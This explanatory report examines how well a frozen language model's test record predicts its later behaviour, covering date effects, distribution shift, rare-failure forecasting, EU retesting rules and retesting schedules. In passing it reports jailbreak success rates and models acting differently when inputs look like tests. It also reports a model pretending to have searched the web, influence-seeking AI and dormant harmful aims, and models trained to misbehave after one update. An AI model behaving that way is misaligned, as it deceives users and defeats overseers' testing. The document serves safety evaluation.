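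Ordinary dates also affected safety tests. One test used 786 jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, which had all worked on Llama 3.2 3B when the prompt gave the date as 26 April 2026. When the date was changed to one of eight random dates between 2024 and 2026, 68–85% of them still worked, depending on the date. Over half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. The test included only prompts that had already worked, so it could not detect prompts that failed on the original date but would work on another. In a separate test, no date in that period significantly changed how often any of the six models refused safe requests.

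Unplanted date effects are therefore common. At realistic dates they look like noise in close decisions. None of these studies found a model that switches to a different, coherent pattern of behaviour on a certain date, as models with planted behaviour can. The studies tested only models of modest size on short tasks, plus one week of GPT-5.1, so the question remains open for frontier models that work as agents.

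### Why a future date in the prompt is not the future

A tester who worries about how a model will behave in 2028 can write "2028" into the system prompt today. If the model misbehaves, the tester has learned something important, but if it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a real prompt in 2028 will contain many other signs of the year.

In 2028, a travel assistant's user might attach a booking made that spring and complain about an airline that didn't exist in 2026. The search results would carry 2028 dates, and the booking software might return an error from a newer version. In the test, everything except the line stating the year still comes from 2026. The test would reveal behaviour that depends only on the stated year, but not behaviour that also requires recent documents, however many prompts the tester ran. The fixed model can't recognise events that happened after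 its training, but it could respond to the number of unfamiliar names and events in its input.

The stated date may not fully replace the model's own assumption about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that it often changed the year a model declared but not the year implied by its verb tenses.

Mismatched cues can also make a model treat the situation as a test. Gemini 3 Pro took the date in its prompt as a sign that its search results were simulated. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, gives "Maybe the environment is using a fake timestamp" as an example of a remark attributing an odd detail to the scenario's designer. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, an unconvincing future date could hide the behaviour the tester wants to find.

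A mismatch can also produce false alarms. The Llama models' prompts give a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, just above the current date. When Zahran and colleagues moved that stated cutoff to before the dates in 1941 and 1963 that had reduced accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B regained most of its lost accuracy. The loss came partly from the combination of the two dates, so a test that changes only one date may cause failures that wouldn't occur in real use.

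*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined whether a model can forecast past events fairly if the prompt tells it to use only what people knew before a certain date. It compared nine models on 470 questions whose answers were already known, some from before each model's training cutoff and some from after it. The instruction did not reproduce real ignorance, because what a model has learned about later events stays in its weights whatever date the prompt gives.

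Testers can make a simulated future more convincing by changing the dates in documents, file names, tool results and search results together, and by adding invented news. This covers more of the possible triggers than a single line in the system prompt. But they have to guess which cues matter, and invented news may differ from real news in ways a model can detect.

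## Do frozen weights make a model's test record a reliable guide?

A test record is a fairly good guide to how often a fixed model will make common, mild mistakes, if its inputs change slowly. It is a much weaker guide to rare, severe failures, because a small change in the inputs can make a rare failure thousands of times more frequent.

### The case for relying on the record

The basic argument, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes, is that a frozen model's test results stay valid until the next version. A defender of this view can add four points:

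- Tests are repeatable. Anyone who doubts an old result can run the same prompts again on the same weights.
- Repairs last. Once someone finds a prompt that makes the model fail, the operator can block it, and no later training will bring the fault back in another form.
- Use is also a test. A model with millions of users meets new topics and tools soon after they appear, and every request that goes well adds to the record.
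- Slow change gives warning. If the mix of inputs shifts a little each month, failures should also rise a little each month, which gives the operator time to act.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, supports part of this case. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. Across three releases, the correlation between these forecast rates and the rates after release was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

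One part of the study comes close to directly testing a fixed model on requests from different periods. GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2's time in service and from its own. The weights and test software were the same, so any difference came from the conversations. If the change in conversations had been the only source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

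A model's test record can be an unreliable guide even when the inputs have barely changed. In their largest error, Williams and colleagues expected that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

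### Where the argument has gaps

A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same input, but its average failure rate can change when the inputs change. Rerunning old prompts measures the failure rate on those prompts more precisely but gives no information about new ones.

Repairs are also narrower than they seem. A filter that blocks one wording of a harmful request may miss another. If the operator instead adds a correction to the system prompt, the text around every request changes, so the old tests no longer match what the model receives.

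Successful use counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. Users notice when a program crashes, but few would spot an outdated safety limit. Past use also covers only conditions that have already occurred.

A model's rate of misbehaviour can vary a lot even during a single deployment. For the median category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a deployment than between one model's deployment and the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

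### How much can a failure rate change?

Mathematicians have a general limit on this change, based on the total variation distance between two distributions. If $P$ is the distribution of test inputs and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs in use, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ can be any set of inputs and "sup" means the largest value over all such sets. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. It is also the smallest share of requests that one would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. If requests move from 90% task A and 10% task B to an even split, and each task stays the same internally, the distance is 0.4.

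*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a standard proof that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can't differ between two distributions by more than this distance. A model's probability of failing on an input is such a quantity, so

$$|R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}}| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the worst case, every request that disappeared was one the model handled well, and every request that replaced it makes the model fail. (If correct answers have changed too, $P$ and $Q$ have to describe pairs of inputs and correct answers.)

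Suppose a model fails on one in a million test inputs and the distance is 0.01. The bound on its failure rate in use is then

$$0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,$$

or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the measured rate. The rate would actually get that high if a phrase that always makes the model fail appeared in one test prompt in a million but in one real prompt in a hundred, perhaps because a popular app had put it in a template.

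The bound allows this increase but doesn't predict it, because the distance is 0.01 however often the new 1% of requests fail. If they also fail once in a million, the overall rate doesn't change. If they fail once in a thousand, the overall rate rises to about 11 in a million.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an example of how loose the bound can be. Suppose the test inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the inputs in use are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.5, so the bound allows the failure rate to rise by 50 percentage points. But no input has become more than twice as common, so the rate can at most double, for example from one in a million to two in a million. For rare failures, the growth of particular kinds of input can matter much more than the total share of traffic that has changed.

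The next table applies the same distance, 0.01, to failures of different frequency.

| Failure rate in tests | Highest rate the bound allows in use | Highest rate divided by test rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 0.0001% | 1.0001% | about 10,000 |

The bound adds one percentage point in every row. That hardly matters for a chatbot that gives a clumsy answer to one question in ten, but it matters a great deal for an agent that wipes a customer's database once in a million tasks, because one percentage point is 10,000 times that failure rate. The same test record is therefore a much better guide to how often the chatbot answers clumsily than to how often the agent wipes a database.

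An operator usually doesn't know the distance either. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample of new documents can't provide by itself. Two samples of long prompts may have no prompt in common, so a direct comparison would put the distance at 1 even if nothing had changed. Grouping the prompts makes the samples comparable but hides any change within a group.

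### The same problem in nuclear safety

Engineers who test software for shutting down nuclear reactors face this problem too. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, note that the international safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in operation. For Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000.

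Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what such tests show if the mix of emergencies changes. Suppose a system passes every test. Let $n_i$ be the number of tests of type $i$, $p_i$ that type's share of real demands, and $1-\alpha$ the desired level of confidence. The failure rate in operation is then at most about

$$\max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The type of demand with the fewest tests relative to its real frequency sets the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five types, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. Only six of those tests are of the rarest type. If that type grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the exact bound rises to 4.0% even though the system hasn't changed, because six passed tests show only that it fails on fewer than 39% of demands of that type.

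The total variation distance in this example is 0.1, so adding it to the original bound of 0.1% would give 10.1%. Knowing the types and the number of tests of each makes the bound much tighter. Running another 300 tests of the rarest type, 10% more testing overall, would bring the bound back to about 0.1%. If a different type grew by ten percentage points instead, the bound could still rise to about 2.3 times its original level.

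This method is harder to apply to language models because testers have to list the types of input in advance, and each type has to be uniform enough for a few tests to represent it. For ordinary software, Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, replaced input types with how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases derived a limit that applies to any change in use. A neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every input, so testers can infer little from which code has run about which behaviours they have covered.

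### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Even if the mix of inputs stays the same, a model that handles billions of requests will fail in ways that a few thousand tests didn't reveal. Researchers at Anthropic tried to forecast such failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability $p$ that each prompt produces a harmful output, instead of checking whether a single reply was harmful. They converted it to a score,

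$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to estimate the worst prompt's score in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

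That improves on counting failures, but Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. They say developers can use data from a beta test to make the two more alike, but that this "does not handle temporal shifts".

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk from the network's internal structure instead, without finding a prompt that causes the failure. For example, if an output is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time independently of the others, the probability of a catastrophic output is $10^{-40}$. At the time of writing, the method hadn't outperformed simpler ones in experiments. The researchers also warn that its estimates could be uninformative about real use if the inputs there differ from those used for the estimates.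 In their most extreme example, a model with harmful aims waits for an input that testers can't create, such as the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

### Gradual drift and abrupt change

How much warning an operator gets depends on how quickly the inputs change. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day and fails on 20% of a new kind of request, which eventually makes up 1% of traffic. If that share grows evenly over 100 days, the assistant fails 20 times on the first day, 40 on the second and 60 on the third, so an operator who fixes the problem after three days will have had 120 failures. If the share reaches 1% overnight, there will have been 6,000. Even if the operator took ten days to fix it during the slower rise, there would be only 1,100 failures.

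Some changes, such as a new date, a major news story or the publication of a working jailbreak, reach every copy of a model at almost the same time. All copies have the same weights, so a thousand firms that use the model have the same weakness. Human employees at those firms would probably make a wider variety of mistakes.

Wide use of a model gives early warning of a failure only if some copies meet the new condition before others. If firms install a software update in different weeks, the first ones to have trouble can alert the rest. A failure triggered by the date changing to 1 January would give much less notice. It would reach users in New Zealand 18 hours before users in New York if the software used local dates, and everyone at once if it used a single world clock. A slow change can also cause a sudden failure, for instance when an agent's growing memory no longer fits in its prompt.

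*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes an extreme case called a correlated automation failure. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures worsen the crisis, which pushes more systems outside their training conditions. Christiano's scenario also involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but a chain of failures could start without them. The scenario is a conjecture about highly automated societies, not a forecast from test data.

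Christiano also questions whether small failures will give enough warning of large ones. He argues that if operators fix small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response. An operator with a good repair record could then become overconfident.

### Can operators close the gap?

One reply is that a model trained on an enormous range of text may handle new inputs much like old ones, such as a request about an unfamiliar company much like one about a familiar company. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had GPT-5 models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These old conversations still gave useful forecasts, though the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT conversations.

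This evidence covers ordinary chat and misbehaviour common enough to measure. The researchers caution that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They also say their results don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools.

Attackers also pose a problem for this reply because they look for inputs that make a model fail. Their requests can therefore be much more dangerous than a random sample of new requests. The Alignment Research Center notes that attackers may put more effort into this search than the testers did.

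Monitoring can catch some failures early. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method for detecting harmful shifts without knowing the correct answers. With enough training data, its false alarm rate stays close to a chosen level, whatever the shift. Its ability to detect a real problem depends on how many new inputs it has examined. Monitoring works best for failures that are frequent and reversible, because it can prevent a failure from recurring but can't undo damage such as a deleted database.

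Some tests remain useful when correct answers change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) recommends checking that a rule holds under changes that should make no difference. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. Similarly, a tester can check whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request regardless of the date in its prompt. Chan suggests these checks, along with classifiers that run during use, for models that keep learning, but thinks they probably won't be sufficient.

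Operators can also limit what the model receives. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini observe in *Bootstrapping confidence* (2021) that autonomous vehicles are easier to assess when they do limited tasks in protected places, as a crane does in a factory or a truck in an open mine. An operator could similarly have a language model fill in a fixed set of forms, with no web access and no date in the prompt unless the task needs one. Such limits keep the inputs closer to those in the tests but remove much of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

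Combining these protections helps most when they fail in different situations, a point Dung and Mai (2025) make about layered AI safety measures in general. Shared mistakes cancel much of the benefit, as they do when models vote on an answer. A new kind of input could easily confuse both a filter and a monitor, particularly if they are fixed models trained on similar data.

### Models updated after testing

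*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that tests of a model's outputs can't guarantee that it will behave well after its weights are updated, even if the testers have unlimited access and the update is a single training step on harmless data.

Two models can give identical outputs on every test and still respond differently to further training. For example, a model might multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. In version A both weights are 1, and in version B they are 10 and 0.1, so both versions return every input unchanged. Each version then takes one training step on an input of 1 with a target of 1.1, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. A's output for that input becomes 1.02 and B's becomes 2.00, because the size of each weight affects how much the other changes in training.

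Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed tests of privacy, safety and honesty but misbehaved after one harmless training step. They trained the models to do this, so the result shows that such models can exist, not that ordinary updates often have this effect.

If a model's weights stay fixed, knowing its output probabilities for every possible input would be enough to know how it will behave. Testers can't get that much information, but more tests bring them closer. If the model will be updated later, even complete information about its present behaviour wouldn't be enough to know how it will behave after the update.

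Keeping an old snapshot avoids this risk, but its inputs can still drift further from those it was tested on. If a firm has tested a new version on this month's requests, it may therefore have better evidence for that version than for a frozen one with a spotless record from two years ago.

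## When should a long-deployed model be tested again?

An operator should retest a fixed model before giving it new tools or new kinds of users, and at regular intervals even if nothing obvious has changed. The law often requires less. In the European Union, a model whose weights and tools stay the same can go for years without a new assessment.

### How long do models stay in use?

Companies that host models decide when to retire them. The table compares the date in each snapshot's name with the date its provider set for ending API access. The dates come from two editions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

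| Snapshot | Date in its name | End of access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
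| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

These periods are much longer than the few months that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2023. The newer snapshots may look short-lived partly because any that will last longer have no retirement date yet. Anthropic tells users that it has historically deprecated most models (announced their retirement) around a year after release.

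When a provider retires a model, operators using it have to move to another model and test that one. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it announced the end of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot only three months ahead.

Once a model is retired, outsiders also usually can't test it again to compare its results with earlier ones. OpenAI scheduled both GPT-4 snapshots from the prime-number study for shutdown in 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat that study through its standard API. A few models remain available after retirement. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

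People can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Dey and colleagues were still reporting experiments on it in 2026. Nobody can switch off downloaded copies remotely or count how many are in use. A manufacturer can also build a model into a device and leave it there for as long as the device works.

### What do European rules require after release?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

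Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, each provider writes a framework describing how it manages model risks in general and a Model Report explaining why a particular model's risks are acceptable. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

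High-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and some AI in medical devices, need a conformity assessment to check that they meet the Act's requirements. Some providers do this check themselves, while others need a certificate from an outside organisation called a notified body. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), these duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

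The next table shows what triggers a new assessment under the code and under *Article 43*, *Article 44* and *Article 111* of the Act. It uses the European Commission's online edition for Articles 43 and 44, and the text as amended in 2026 for Article 111.

| Duty | Does time alone trigger it? | What else triggers it? |
|---|---|---|
| Update a Model Report (code) | Every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | New tools, changed use, serious incidents, outdated tests |
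| Review the company's framework (code) | Yes, every 12 months | Serious incidents, materially changed risks |
| Repeat a conformity assessment (Article 43) | No | A substantial modification |
| Renew a notified body's certificate (Article 44) | Yes, after at most four or five years | None |
| Bring an older high-risk system under the Act (Article 111) | Only if it is meant for public authorities, by 2 August 2030 | A significant change to its design |

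Providers can skip the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and access let it do) haven't changed, so a frozen model with the same tools doesn't need one. The six-monthly rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among its provider's most capable. The rule therefore covers new models better than old ones, although an old model's tests are more likely to be out of date.

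The code's other triggers matter more for an ageing model. A provider must repeat the full risk assessment if people's use of the model changes materially, or if something undermines the "external validity" of its tests (how well they predict the model's behaviour outside testing). Both can happen while the weights stay the same. The provider must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. It could use that list to set its own limits, such as a maximum share of traffic from agents.

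CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's risk process is for major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. A frozen model may go years without either, so whether its provider reassesses it depends largely on how well the provider monitors its use.

Under Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a high-risk system can count as new if its operating system, software architecture or intended purpose changes, even if its weights stay the same. A gradual change in users' requests doesn't obviously qualify. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems, but it sets no date for repeating the original tests.

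A certificate for AI in a medical device can last five years, but the hosted snapshots listed above lasted between one and just over three years. A manufacturer that relied on one of those snapshots would have to replace it before the certificate expired, and would probably need a new assessment. The manufacturer could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the weights, but the model might then run for five years with monitoring as the main check on it.

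The rules for older systems favour unchanged designs most strongly. If a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties don't apply to the tool unless it is meant for public authorities. The Council explains that the company can also keep selling units of the same type and model. This spares companies the cost of certifying existing products but gives them a reason to leave an ageing model in place.

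### Three ways to schedule tests

Tests at fixed intervals are easy to plan and can catch problems that nobody expected. Their main drawback is delay. If a problem starts at a random moment, an operator that tests every six months will find it three months later on average, provided the test can detect it. A test run in the same week every year can also miss seasonal requests, such as tax questions.

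An operator can instead test when monitoring shows a large change, such as in the share of requests that a filter flags. This catches changes in user requests fairly quickly, but it can't detect a changed fact if people keep asking the same questions. A badly chosen threshold also causes false alarms. For example, personal use of Claude rises at weekends, so a monitor that compared each Saturday with the day before could raise an alarm every week.

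Testing around events makes it easier to choose the right test prompts. An operator that adds a tool, opens the product to a new group of users or rewrites the system prompt knows what has changed and can often test before the change reaches anyone. Some outside events also have known dates, such as a new year or a new tax rule. But slow changes have no obvious starting point, and the owners of a website that an agent uses can redesign it without telling the agent's operator.

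The three methods miss different problems, so an operator should combine them. It could block each new tool until the model passes tests that use it, set a maximum time between tests, and test sooner if monitoring shows something unusual. The code allows this, because signatories can schedule lighter tests by time, user access or affordances.

The maximum interval should depend on what a test costs and how much harm a delay does. Suppose daily failures increase by $g$ every day, each failure costs $h$, and a round of tests costs $C$ and lets the operator correct the whole increase. Over $T$ days the extra failures add up to about $gT^2/2$, so the average daily cost of tests and extra failures is

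$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{hgT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{hg}}.$$

If a round of testing costs 5,000 dollars and daily failures grow by one every day, the best interval between rounds is about 71 days when each failure costs 2 dollars and about seven days when each costs 200 dollars. Testing should therefore be ten times as frequent when failures cost a hundred times as much. The formula assumes slow, steady growth in failures, so it doesn't apply to sudden changes such as a new tool.

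### What to rerun and what to write anew

Each round of testing needs both old and new prompts. Repeating the old prompts can reveal an unannounced update to the model, and the new ones show how it handles the inputs it receives now.

Providers sometimes make it difficult to repeat an old test exactly. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Operators can repeat tests that ran at temperature zero only on an earlier API version, and only with older models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tool and its stored prompts. Operators should therefore keep prompts, outputs and grading rules in their own files.

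Most of the new prompts should come from a random sample of recent requests, with private details removed and current documents, tools and dates included. A random sample contains few rare requests, so testers can add more of the dangerous ones, as long as they weight each type by its real share of requests when they calculate the average failure rate. They also have to work out the correct answers again, which may be the slowest part of the test.

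A few prompts should describe situations that haven't occurred yet, such as an agent's use of a permission that it will gain next month.

The operator can add the new prompts to the old set in the next round. It should still report the results on the new prompts separately, because recent scores usually predict the next score better than an average over many years.

### How many prompts does a round need?

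Suppose a model failed on 2% of prompts last year, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to 4%. Each round uses a fresh random sample. Two common standards for such a comparison are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. They correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on a standard bell curve. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new failure rates, the number of prompts per round is about

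$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

For 2% and 4%, this gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per round. The operator would expect about 23 failures in the first round and 46 in the second. With 200 prompts per round, it would expect 4 and 8, and would detect the doubling only about one time in five.

| Rise in the failure rate | Prompts per round |
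|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 118,000 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, detecting that its rate has doubled takes about ten times as many prompts. A person who needs five minutes to grade each reply would spend 95 hours on 1,140 replies and almost five working years on 118,000. For the rarest failures, testing suspected causes directly makes more sense.

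AI graders are faster, but their mistakes make a real change harder to detect. If a grader catches every failure but also wrongly fails 3% of good replies, a rise in the true failure rate from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 4.9% to 6.9%. The operator then needs about 2,300 prompts per round to detect the change.

Old prompts need a smaller sample because the operator can compare each prompt's new result with its earlier one. Suppose 2.2% of prompts change from success to failure and 0.2% change from failure to success. The failure rate then rises by two percentage points, and about 470 prompts are enough to detect the rise. New prompts have no earlier result to compare with, so they account for most of the testing work.

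Because frequent testing also produces more false alarms, an operator should repeat a surprising test on a second sample before acting on the result.

### Who should test open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models can't see most of the inputs their models receive, and they can't take back copies. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include model recalls, began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could stop downloads from the developer's site but couldn't reach copies on other people's computers. The code's security rules reflect this by ending a provider's duty to protect the weights from theft once it publishes them.

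Requiring a developer to retest every old release indefinitely would be expensive and might achieve little. The developer would have to guess what inputs each release now receives, and it couldn't make anyone act on the results. Operators who run the copies are better placed to test them, because they see the real requests and usually control the serving software. They can also check that the weights file hasn't changed, so they have less need to replay old prompts.

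Small operators may not have 95 hours to grade replies. Developers could help them by publishing test prompts and warning about known failures. Several monitoring methods the code suggests, including watching public forums and paying people who report faults, don't require access to users' logs. The code also suggests keeping weights private at first. A developer that offers only hosted access for a few months can find some problems while it can still withdraw the model.

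### When a test finds a decline

A worse test result doesn't always justify replacing the model, because a replacement can fail in new ways. It may add formatting that users' software can't handle, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did, or lose facts when it takes over an agent's memory. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models creates safety risks, forces users to migrate and leaves researchers with fewer models to compare.

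Some users may also resist a change. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a campaign to keep GPT-4o. It also describes a critic who saw the campaign as a symptom of the model's flaws, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences. Users' loyalty is therefore weak evidence that an old model is still safe.

The operator can often make a less drastic repair, such as correcting the system prompt, improving retrieval, withdrawing a permission or no longer using the model for the task that went wrong. Each repair changes the model's inputs, so it needs a test too, but the operator can focus the test on the part of the product that changed.

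An operator considering a replacement should test both models on the same current requests. If it compared the new model's score today with the old model's score from last year, it couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from a year of changes in the requests. OpenAI recommends comparing outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before switching.

Grading 1,140 replies from each model would take one person 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. That fits within Anthropic's 60-day notice period but leaves less than four weeks to fix whatever the new model gets wrong. An operator can save some of that time by preparing its prompts and grading rules before a retirement notice arrives.
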